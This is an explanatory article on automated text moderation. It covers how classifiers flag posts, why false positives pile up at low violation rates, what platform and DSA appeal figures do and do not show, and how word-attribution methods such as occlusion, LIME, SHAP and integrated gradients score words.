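# Explaining and checking automated flags in text moderation: word highlights, error analysis and false positives

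## How a post is flagged and reviewed

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on a platform under its rules. Large platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so they use programs called classifiers to score each post for breaking a rule. When the score is high enough, the classifier flags the post as a probable violation. Some flagged posts break no rule, and two groups of methods help people examine these mistakes. Explanation methods estimate which words in a post contributed most to its score, and often highlight those words on screen. Error analysis collects many mistakes and sorts them by cause.

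Platforms automated moderation gradually. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, traces this history from spam filters, keyword lists and programs that match uploads against known illegal images. In 2017, Facebook gave its first account of using AI against violent extremist posts. When the 2020 pandemic abruptly cut the number of human moderators at work, platforms relied much more on software, and they continued to do so after the emergency ended.

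### From score to decision

Suppose that a user posts this sentence, which once appeared in the *New York Times*:

> For many Africans, the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is **black** against **black**.

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) reports that a hate-speech classifier flagged this sentence, although it is a remark about ethnic conflict and attacks nobody. The bold type replaces the paper's underlining of an identity term, which is a word that names a social group. A highlight in a moderation tool looks much the same, but a program chooses the words by their attribution scores, which measure how much each word contributed to the classifier's score. The same classifier also correctly flagged a post from the social network Gab that used the same identity term and called black people the world's most backward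 race.

A classifier's score usually lies between 0 and 1, and the platform flags a post if its score is above a threshold. Suppose the *Times* sentence scores 0.87. The platform would flag it with a threshold of 0.7, but with a threshold of 0.9 the post would stay up and nobody would look at it, even though the classifier and the score are the same.

Platforms decide what to do with a flagged post in a separate step. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a second system that chooses whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human review team. Platforms commonly set a second, higher cut-off above which they remove posts without human review. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), a study of professional moderators at Snapchat,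 describes the usual arrangement, in which the platform immediately removes posts flagged with high confidence, and trained reviewers judge the other flagged posts and those that users have reported.

The confidence cut-off for removing a post determines how much work is left for human reviewers. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested a cut-off of 0.8 and measured the share of decisions that reached it, which a platform could then automate, and the share of those decisions that were correct. A platform needs both figures because a cut-off that clears most of the queue is of little use if too many of the cleared decisions are wrong.

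Posts sent to human reviewers wait in a queue. In November 2024 Meta said that it orders its queue by three factors: how much harm a post could do, how fast people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break a rule. The classifier's score can therefore affect both whether a post goes to review and where it is placed in the queue. A reviewer then decides whether the post breaks the rule. That decision also becomes training data for later versions of the classifier, so a reviewer who wrongly confirms a flag may cause more wrong flags of the same kind.

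If the platform removes the post, its author can usually appeal. In the process Calabrese and colleagues describe, the same trained reviewers handle appeals and decide whether a flag was a mistake. Appeals can correct only wrong removals, so a harmful post that the classifier missed is found only if somebody reports it.

Comparing the classifier's output with the right answer gives four possible outcomes.

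| | The post breaks the rule | The post breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above the threshold** | Right flag (true positive) | Wrong flag (false positive) |
| **Score below the threshold** | Miss (false negative) | Right pass (true negative) |

The *Times* sentence belongs in the upper right cell even if a reviewer clears it a minute later, because the flag was still wrong. Clearing it quickly only reduces the harm. Moving the threshold shifts posts between the rows. A higher threshold turns some wrong flags into right passes, but also some right flags into misses. No threshold removes both kinds of error, because in practice the scores of harmful and harmless posts overlap.

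The table's columns are less certain than they look, because the count of wrong flags depends on who judges whether each post breaks the rule. Platforms generally treat the professional reviewer's judgement as the truth. Calabrese and colleagues compared the judgements of 25 Snapchat moderators with labels that paid online workers had given to a public collection of posts. The moderators matched the labels between 73% and 92% of the time. Some of that gap is probably moderator error and some is error in the labels.

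### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest kind is the word-weight model. Training gives every word in its vocabulary a weight, positive if the word appears more in rule-breaking posts and negative if it appears more in harmless ones. To score a post, the model adds up the weights of the words in it, adds a constant, and squeezes the total *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = constant + sum of (weight × number of appearances)

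Suppose the constant is −2.0, "hatred" has a weight of 1.5, "black" has a weight of 1.2, and every other word in the *Times* sentence has a weight of 0. "Black" appears twice, so z = −2.0 + 1.5 + 2.4 = 1.9, and the score is 0.87. Word order doesn't affect the score, so a sentence about hatred and a hateful sentence get the same score if they use the same words. But anyone with access to the model can read its weights. Kennedy and colleagues read the weights of a model they had trained on posts from Gab and picked out 25 identity words, including "black", "muslim" and "homosexual", from its most heavily weighted features.

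The second kind is the fine-tuned language model, and the research often uses BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT first learns general patterns of language from a large body of text. Engineers then fine-tune it by training it further on posts that people have labelled as breaking or not breaking a rule. The finished classifier puts a marker in front of the post and passes everything through a stack of layers, which change the numbers representing each word according to the words around it. A last step turns the marker's numbers into two outputs, one for "hate" and one for "not hate". The effect of the word "black" therefore depends on the sentence rather than on a fixed weight. Nobody can read that effect directly from the model, so explanation methods have to estimate it.

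Sensitivity to context helps to a limited extent. Kennedy and colleagues trained a word-weight model and BERT, which can use context, on the same 24,353 Gab posts, of which 2,027 were labeled "hate". On new Gab posts, BERT reached an F1 of about 68, against 60 for the word-weight model. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations that the classifier catches; 100 is perfect.) The researchers also tested both models on 12,500 *Times* articles containing identity terms, nearly all of which they could assume to be free of hate speech. The word-weight model left 76% of the articles unflagged and BERT 78%. This shows that a model able to use context may still fail to do so, but the share flagged doesn't estimate everyday error, because the articles were chosen for containing difficult words.

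The third kind is a large language model that is given the rule in writing. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual form, in which a single prompt combines an instruction, the policy text and the post, and the model estimates the probability that the post violates the policy. The paper's sample prompt also includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts.

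A platform still needs a number to compare with a threshold. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok gets one in a system for judging videos. The system restricts the model's answer to "Yes" or "No", takes the raw value the model assigns to each, and computes e^Yes / (e^Yes + e^No). This is the same formula as in the word-weight model, except that z is now the "Yes" value minus the "No" value, so a difference of 1.9 gives a score of 0.87. The platform compares this score with the threshold as before.

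A policy team can change a written rule by editing text. With an ordinary trained classifier, a new policy requires new labelled data and more training, which *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) gives as a reason for separating the policy from the classifier. However, *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions about posts that have not changed. At TikTok, prompting alone was not enough. Before any training on moderation examples, the language model had a best F1 of 31, below the 37 of a conventional video classifier. After training, it reached 61. The model was small by present standards, but the case shows that "prompted" and "trained" overlap in practice.

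### What platforms use in 2026

Trained classifiers still run moderation on most social platforms, according to Сизов's Ukrainian-language news report from October 2026, *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*. Word-weight models are now used mainly as a point of comparison in research. Large language models are spreading quickly, and often run after a program that needs less computation has done the first sorting. At TikTok, a filter that compares new videos with known bad ones discards 97.5% of the traffic, and Wang and colleagues run the language model only on what remains.

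Meta went further in March, when it announced that it would bring more advanced AI systems into enforcement and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. The target for some formats was above 90% by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which drew on the *Financial Times*. The language model takes over work that human reviewers did, so the second look at a post may no longer involve a person.

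Meta and its employees disagree about whether this has reduced wrong flags. In November, employees told the *Guardian* that the new systems often wrongly remove posts, particularly in languages other than English. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports both accounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They could both be true, because an average can improve while decisions in some languages get worse.

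Decision models are a newer design, between the classifier and the language model. They read a written policy but return only a choice or a probability. Mazzoni and Failla call them System One Models. The best known, Jev, came out in September 2026. In October the company Musubi released one for moderation that applies a policy in under 50 milliseconds. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's stated confidence could help select posts for human review in several of their tests, although it did not consistently match how often the model was right.

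### The end of the Perspective API

Much of the research on wrong flags is based on the Perspective API, which is about to shut down. This free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has scored comments for "toxicity" since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it.

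They also describe several faults in the score. Perspective reads a short text with no information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what, so an insult between friends gets the same score as the same insult to a stranger. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection of comments that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section, so a score of 0.87 does not mean that 87 in 100 such comments are toxic. Researchers nonetheless count texts as toxic above a threshold such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a widely used set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that these faults are so well documented partly because Jigsaw published more about its tool than its competitors did.

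Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, cites lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving elsewhere. Discourse, which makes forum software, has advised users of its Perspective plugin to switch to general language models. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, while with models such as Llama Guard, whoever writes the prompt supplies the definition.

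Findings about Perspective are still good evidence of how a trained classifier goes wrong, but after December nobody will be able to use it to score new text. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers will be able to use these to check old results, but not to test how changing a word affects the score.

### Who needs an explanation

The person whose post was removed, the reviewer who judges it and the engineer who maintains the classifier may all ask why the post was flagged, but they need different answers.

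A post's author wants to know which rule the platform applied and how to contest the decision. Meta has built an assistant that is meant to make both easier to find. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists better explanations to users among the hoped-for benefits of language models. Word highlights would do little to explain a decision to the author. Someone who had posted the *Times* sentence would learn that "black" raised the score, but not what they had supposedly done wrong.

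Most of the methods and experiments described below serve the reviewer or the engineer. A reviewer has to decide quickly whether a single post breaks the rule. Calabrese and colleagues timed Snapchat moderators, who spent about 18 seconds on each post. An explanation is useful if it helps the reviewer find the decisive passage sooner, but it can do harm if it draws attention away from the rest of the sentence.

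The engineer needs to know how the classifier behaves in general, and a single post gives only limited evidence of that. Kennedy and colleagues averaged the attribution scores of words across a whole test set and found "mosques", "jews" and "muslim" among the twenty highest, alongside outright slurs. They then retrained the classifier to put less weight on identity terms taken by themselves.

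## False positives and what they cost

A flag is a false positive if the post does not break the rule, and there are at least three standards for deciding whether it does. Platforms go by their written policy. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), for example, counts removed posts that complied with the company's Community Standards. Researchers usually have several people label each post and take the majority view. A third option is to ask members of the group the words concern.

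### Three standards of correctness

Suppose a platform has this rule: "No slurs, insults or threats. Users may quote them to report or condemn abuse." The table gives illustrative verdicts under each of the three standards for four posts that a classifier might flag.

| Post | Written rule | Majority of raters, who see only the text | People concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur: "Happy Pride to my fellow queers" | Breaks it, if the platform lists "queer" as a slur | Probably harmless | Mostly harmless, with some dissent |
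| Quoted insult: "A man on the bus called me a stupid cow" | Allowed, as a report of abuse | Harmless | Harmless; the author was the target |
| News report: the *Times* sentence on ethnic hatred | Allowed | Harmless | Probably harmless |
| Joke between friends: "Touch my chips again, idiot, and I'll kill you" | Breaks it | Divided, since they cannot see the friendship | Harmless |

A flag on the quoted insult or the news report is wrong by all three standards. The platform would count a flag on the joke as right, because the rule as written makes no exception for friends. If that seems absurd, the policy team has to change the rule, because a better classifier would only apply the existing one more consistently.

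Reclaimed slurs are a harder case because members of the affected community disagree about them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), whose authors belong to communities that have reclaimed the slurs they study, reports that automated moderation fails to capture these differing attitudes. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) used community members' judgments as its standard. Its six annotators answered a call for transgender and non-binary people, and two of them judged each combination of sentence and slur. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how many members, or what share of them, must consider a use harmful before it counts as harmful.

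Classifiers do badly on posts with reclaimed slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, cites an earlier test of Detoxify on sentences containing such slurs. Detoxify's F1 was 25 out of 100 when the speaker belonged to the group the slur targets and 59 when the speaker was an outsider. F1 reflects both wrong flags and misses, so the gap doesn't show how many sentences were wrongly flagged.

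The written policy is a firmer standard, but people still have to apply it. Meta checks its removals by having people relabel a sample of them. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may judge the same item, with a third breaking any tie, so the policy standard also ends in a majority vote among two or three people. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, adds that the second judge must use the same evidence and the same version of the policy as the first. If the platform relaxes a rule in June, a removal in May that was right under the old rule does not become a false positive.

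### False positive rate and precision

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right. A classifier can have both a low false positive rate and low precision. In an invented example, a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, 1% of which break a rule. The classifier catches 90% of those and flags 2% of the harmless posts. That makes 9,000 correct flags and 19,800 false ones, so precision is about 31%.

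| | Break the rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 / 28,800, or about 31%. More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, although the classifier leaves 98% of harmless posts alone. Harmless posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so 2% of the harmless posts is a larger number than 90% of the violations. If *v* is the share of posts that break the rule, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches (its recall) and *f* the false positive rate, then

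precision = v × r / (v × r + (1 − v) × f)

The same classifier would have 83% precision if 10% of posts broke the rule, but only 8% if 0.2% did. Real violation rates are often at the low end. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, although Meta measures prevalence by views, not posts. To reach 90% precision in the original example without missing more violations, the classifier could wrongly flag only 1,000 posts, about 0.1% of the harmless ones.

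Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides this problem. It is 97.9% in the example, and a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, nonetheless makes large platforms publish accuracy along with precision and recall for their automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first figures in the common format, for the second half of 2025. These are five of the platforms:

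| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (user content) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems catch only about half of violations, probably because nearly all posts are harmless. The platforms calculated these figures themselves, and Trujillo and colleagues advise treating them with caution. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country, although the template specifies a breakdown by language. This makes it hard to see whether the errors mainly affect speakers of smaller languages.

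According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals worldwide in that quarter was wrong, and those mistakes came to less than one in 1,000 of all the pieces of content that users produced. The second rate is low, but it is a share of hundreds of billions of pieces, and one in 1,000 of 100 billion is 100 million.

By the middle of 2026, Meta put its precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These averages cover decisions by both human reviewers and software, and they are a poor guide to precision under any single rule. Precision for hate speech, for example, could be much lower than 91%. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, so it measures precision separately for each type of harm before adding up the mistakes.

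### When a flag is worth its cost

Whether a precision of 31% is acceptable depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, c_FP the cost of a wrong flag and c_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that right decisions cost nothing. If the platform flags the post, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it leaves the post alone, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

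(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a wrong flag is three times as harmful as a miss, the platform should flag a post only when its estimated probability of breaking the rules is above 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally harmful, and 0.1 if a miss does nine times as much harm as a wrong flag.

The same reasoning shows whether the invented classifier is worth running. Each of its 9,000 right flags prevents the harm of a miss, and each of its 19,800 wrong flags causes harm. The classifier does more good than harm only if a miss is more than 2.2 times as harmful as a wrong flag. If wrong flags were the more harmful mistake, the platform would do better to switch the classifier off than to keep it at its present threshold.

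The rule requires a score that is a real probability, and many scores, including Perspective's, are not. It also requires an estimate of the harm each mistake does, which depends on what happens after the flag. Sending a harmless post to a reviewer wastes some seconds of work, while deleting it takes the post away from its author. That difference justifies the higher cut-off that platforms set for automatic removal.

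### Who bears the cost

False positives take up reviewers' time. Snapchat's moderators took 18 seconds per post. At that rate, reviewers would need 144 hours to check the 28,800 flags in the example, and would spend 99 of those hours on harmless posts.

Authors can lose far more, especially when the platform closes a whole account. In March 2026 Meta told Camille Hanson that it would delete the Facebook and Instagram accounts, with nearly a million followers, through which she and her husband ran an English-teaching business. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta accused her of fraud and rejected her appeal after a week, with no further review. Meta also deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized her accounts, and she got them back only after the *New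 York Times* intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and to let a person review appeals. Meta said its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper raised.

Other mistakes come from faulty software. Washenko (2026), in *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May*, reports that a bug may have caused around 8,200 wrongful bans on the chat service Discord. Meta admits in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period at the end of 2025.

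It is not clear that a text classifier made any of these mistakes. A platform may infer fraud from an account's behaviour as well as its words, and neither Discord's bug nor Meta's is known to have involved text classification. Rodney's case may not strictly be a false positive. If the hackers posted illegal material, the flag on it was correct, and Meta's mistake was to punish her for what they posted.

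Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for users in the EU, describes similar cases. In one, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude photograph although the photographer had blurred it as Meta's rules require. The photographer complained in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. In another, TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech over content that, in the Centre's view, did not degrade anyone from a protected group. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) does not say whether that content was text. Such cases show how much a wrong decision can harm a user, but not how often text classifiers cause one.

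False positives affect some groups more often than others, such as people who use reclaimed slurs about themselves. Classifiers that react to identity terms put other groups at risk. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the appeals process gives less protection to groups that seldom appeal. The platform also loses users' trust and has to handle their complaints.

### The dispute over Meta's newer systems

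In November 2026, Meta employees told the *Guardian* about content being wrongly removed, particularly in languages other than English. Language is more clearly a factor in these mistakes. Harrison Dupré also reports that some of the remaining teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that employees said users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected.

Meta replied that its models made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and that users can appeal. Earlier in the year, The Decoder had reported the same figure, along with an insider's objection that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and had too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

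On Meta's test posts, the newer systems would make 87 mistakes for every 100 made by human reviewers. Meta's statement does not give the actual number of mistakes, separate wrong removals from missed violations, or break down the results by language. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's own experts are in charge of evaluating the systems. An average improvement is still plausible, because Meta's reported precision on Instagram rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% by mid-2026, although on Facebook it hardly moved. The newer systems cannot account for all of the Instagram rise, because Meta only began to deploy them in March.

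### What appeals measure

Appeals seem to offer a way to count wrong flags without relying on the company's own tests. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found a reversal rate of 39.1%, ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN.

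A reversal rate of 39% is the share of appeals that succeed, not the share of all removals that are wrong. People who believe the platform has wronged them are presumably more likely to appeal, but some of them give up or never learn that they can. The totals also mix posts with accounts and product listings, so they measure text moderation even less directly.

Agarwal and colleagues propose instead using the number of reversals as a minimum for the number of mistakes. If each reversal is a genuine admission of error, a platform that reverses 47,000 of 1,000,000 removals has made at least 47,000 mistakes. Mistakes that nobody appealed would add to that total. If a share ε of the reversals are not genuine admissions, the minimum falls to (1 − ε) × 47,000. If the platform had promised an error rate of at most 3%, or 30,000 mistakes, it would have broken that promise unless ε was more than 36%.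 A low count doesn't show that the platform kept its promise, because a platform can lower the count by granting fewer appeals.

A platform may reverse a removal for reasons other than error. The author may supply new evidence, the policy may have changed, or the platform may restore the post out of goodwill. Meta warns against reading its count of restored content as a count of mistakes, and gives the example of posts it removed because they contained a malicious link and restored once the link was no longer harmful. It also restores some posts in a later quarter than it removed them, so the restorations in a quarter may not correspond to the removals in that quarter.

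TikTok reported taking about 258.7 million actions on its own initiative under its terms in the second half of 2025. It also reported 15.4 million complaints and reversed its decision in 46.2% of them, or about 7.1 million. If the complaints all concerned these actions, at least 2.8% of the actions would have been wrong, slightly more than the 2.4% implied by TikTok's reported precision of 97.6%. But the complaints may concern other kinds of decision or earlier months, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend checking for such a mismatch before drawing any conclusion about quality. The DSA does not define accuracy, so a platform may also calculate it from appeal outcomes, but those outcomes cannot then be used to check it.

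A different weakness of independent review is that a body can rule against the platform without seeing the content. Maynard found that 85.5% of decisions by out-of-court bodies went against the platform, but default rulings probably explain much of that figure. Appeals Centre Europe rules for the user by default when the platform fails to supply the content, and such rulings made up 72% of its decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Where its staff reviewed a removal, they disagreed with the platform in 52% of cases. That figure covers nearly 600 disputes, and only ones that users cared enough to pursue.

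### When misses cost more

The Appeals Centre's staff disagreed with platforms more often about posts left up than about posts taken down. They overturned 63% of the decisions to leave posts up that they reviewed, including 70% of those about reported hate speech and 75% of those about violence and crime. Many of these disputes came from campaign groups that look for violations, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often platforms miss violations, but they do show that some clear violations stay online after somebody reports them. The Centre reviewed 20 cases of racist comments about a football match, many comparing Black players to monkeys, and found against Meta in all of them.

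Misses can also be harder to undo. The Centre made more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out, and most of the violating posts remained online. The target of a missed threat may not know about it until somebody acts on it, whereas an author can contest the removal of their own post. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues against cutting moderation staff because Meta's earlier failures allowed online abuse to turn quickly into persecution offline.

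Removing less content reduces wrong removals, but it can also leave more harmful content up. After Meta loosened its enforcement in 2025, Social Media Today noted that fewer removals would bring fewer mistakes, and that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had fallen by 20%.

The cost rule allows a separate threshold for each category. For a crude joke, a wrong flag may well be the worse mistake. For a threat of violence, a platform might decide that a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong flag, and so flag everything above 0.1. About nine in ten of the posts just above that threshold would be harmless. That is tolerable if a reviewer checks them promptly, but much less so if the platform deletes them at once.

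## How words are scored and highlighted

An attribution method gives each word in a post a score, and a display turns the scores into highlights. The score always comes from comparing the post with something else, such as the same post without the word. Two methods can give the same word very different scores without either being wrong, because they compare the post with different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions.

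### Word weights

A word-weight model needs no separate explanation method because it computes a sum in which each word contributes its weight times the number of times it appears. These contributions plus the constant equal z, not the score itself, so a tool has to make clear which of the two it is explaining.

Most other methods try to produce the same kind of sum for classifiers that don't contain one:

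score ≈ base value + contribution of word 1 + contribution of word 2 + …

The base value is the score of an empty or neutral text. A positive contribution makes a flag more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The method has to estimate these contributions from the classifier's behaviour.

### Occlusion: removing one word at a time

The simplest way to do that is to remove a word, run the classifier again and record the change:

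attribution score = score of the post − score of the post without the word

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) is an early application of this idea, called occlusion, to text. It lists words with negative scores, meaning that removing them improved the classifier's prediction. In the unfavourable film review "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", "pleasing" scored −0.84.

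Some versions delete the word, while others replace it with a blank placeholder. Either way, the classifier has to score a text unlike those it was trained on, so part of the change in score may come from how unusual the text is.

Occlusion also goes wrong when a post contains more evidence than the classifier needs. In the invented post "Nobody asked you, you pathetic moron", for example, only "pathetic" and "moron" might affect the score.

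| Insulting words left in the post | Score |
|---|---|
| "pathetic" and "moron" | 0.95 |
| "pathetic" only | 0.93 |
| "moron" only | 0.93 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either insult alone lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.93, so occlusion gives each one a score of 0.02. If the tool highlights only words that score above 0.1, the reviewer sees a post flagged at 0.95 with no words highlighted. The reviewer might well conclude that the insults had little to do with the flag, although together they account for 0.85 of the score.

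Negation causes a different mistake. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence containing "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so occlusion treats "interesting" as a negative word.

### LIME: fitting a simple model to altered copies

Occlusion makes only one altered copy of the post for each word. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes thousands, and removes many different combinations of words:

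1. Copy the post several thousand times and delete a random selection of words from each copy.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
4. Choose a limited number of words and fit a weighted sum of them that predicts the recorded outputs as closely as possible.
5. Use each word's coefficient in that sum as its attribution score.

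If *f(c)* is the classifier's output for a copy *c* and *g(c)* is the prediction of the simple model, step 4 looks for the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(c) × [f(c) − g(c)]², where π(c) = exp(−D(c)² / σ²)

D(c) is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The method treats the classifier as a black box whose output can be a probability or a yes or no. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a decision by a conventional classifier in under three seconds on a laptop.

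LIME assumes that a simple sum of word weights describes the classifier well enough for texts similar to the post. If the classifier reacts mainly to combinations of words, no such sum may fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies of the post and showing the user the result.

The scores also depend on the weights, and nothing about the post or the classifier shows which weights are right. Suppose LIME has one copy of each version in the table above. If the original has a weight of 1, the versions with one insult have 0.5 each and the version with neither has 0.1, the best fit gives each insult a score of 0.18. With equal weights, it gives each insult 0.425.

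The random deletions also cause variation, since a second run uses different copies. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, because copies far from the original are given little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values avoid the arbitrary choice of weights. They come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to share a joint payoff. The method adds the words to an empty text one by one and measures how much each raises the score. That amount depends on the order of the words added, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

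| Order | "pathetic" adds | "moron" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "pathetic", then "moron" | 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83 | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 |
| "moron", then "pathetic" | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 | 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83 |
| **Average** | **0.425** | **0.425** |

The two scores add up to 0.85, exactly the difference in score between the full post and the post without insults. A reviewer would see both words highlighted equally strongly. Occlusion gave 0.02 because it uses only the last step of each order, where everything else is already in place.

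For a post of *n* words, the general formula for word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, |S| is the number of words in *S*, and f(S) is the score when only the words in *S* are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

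Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the SHAP framework in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proved that only Shapley values meet all three of its conditions. The contributions must add up to the score, absent words must get zero, and a word's share must not fall if the classifier changes so that the word adds at least as much to the score in every combination. Shapley values are therefore the natural choice for anyone who accepts these conditions, but the proof doesn't settle what f(S) should be when some words are absent.

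One option is to replace each missing word with a blank. SHAP instead averages the score over texts that contain the words in *S*. This average is hard to estimate, so the software often fills the gaps as if words were independent of one another. But words depend on each other, so a random word is a poor substitute for "Merry" in "Merry Christmas". Sarpong and Commey point out that the two ways of filling gaps, with or without regard to the remaining words, agree only when the words are independent. They advise researchers to state which one they used.

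The number of combinations is a practical obstacle. Each additional word doubles it, and a 20-word post has 1,048,576. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the classifier on a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but with weights that would give the exact Shapley values if it used every combination. A combination of *s* words out of *n* gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

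where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. The formula gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all the words or hardly any of them. LIME has little use for the nearly empty copies, yet in the invented post these reveal how much a single insult can do.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The methods so far remove whole words. Gradient methods instead use the list of numbers with which a neural classifier represents each word. The gradient measures how quickly the score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly, and the program can calculate the gradients for all the words in one backward pass through the network.

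A gradient measures only how the score responds to very small changes in the post, so it can miss important words when the score is already near its maximum. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but is nearly flat at x = 1, where its gradient is only 0.034. The post with two insults probably has the same problem. At 0.95, a small change to either word would hardly affect the score, so plain gradients would tend to miss both, as occlusion does.

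Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up the gradients along a path. Their method, integrated gradients, begins at a neutral input called the baseline and moves in a straight line to the real post:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

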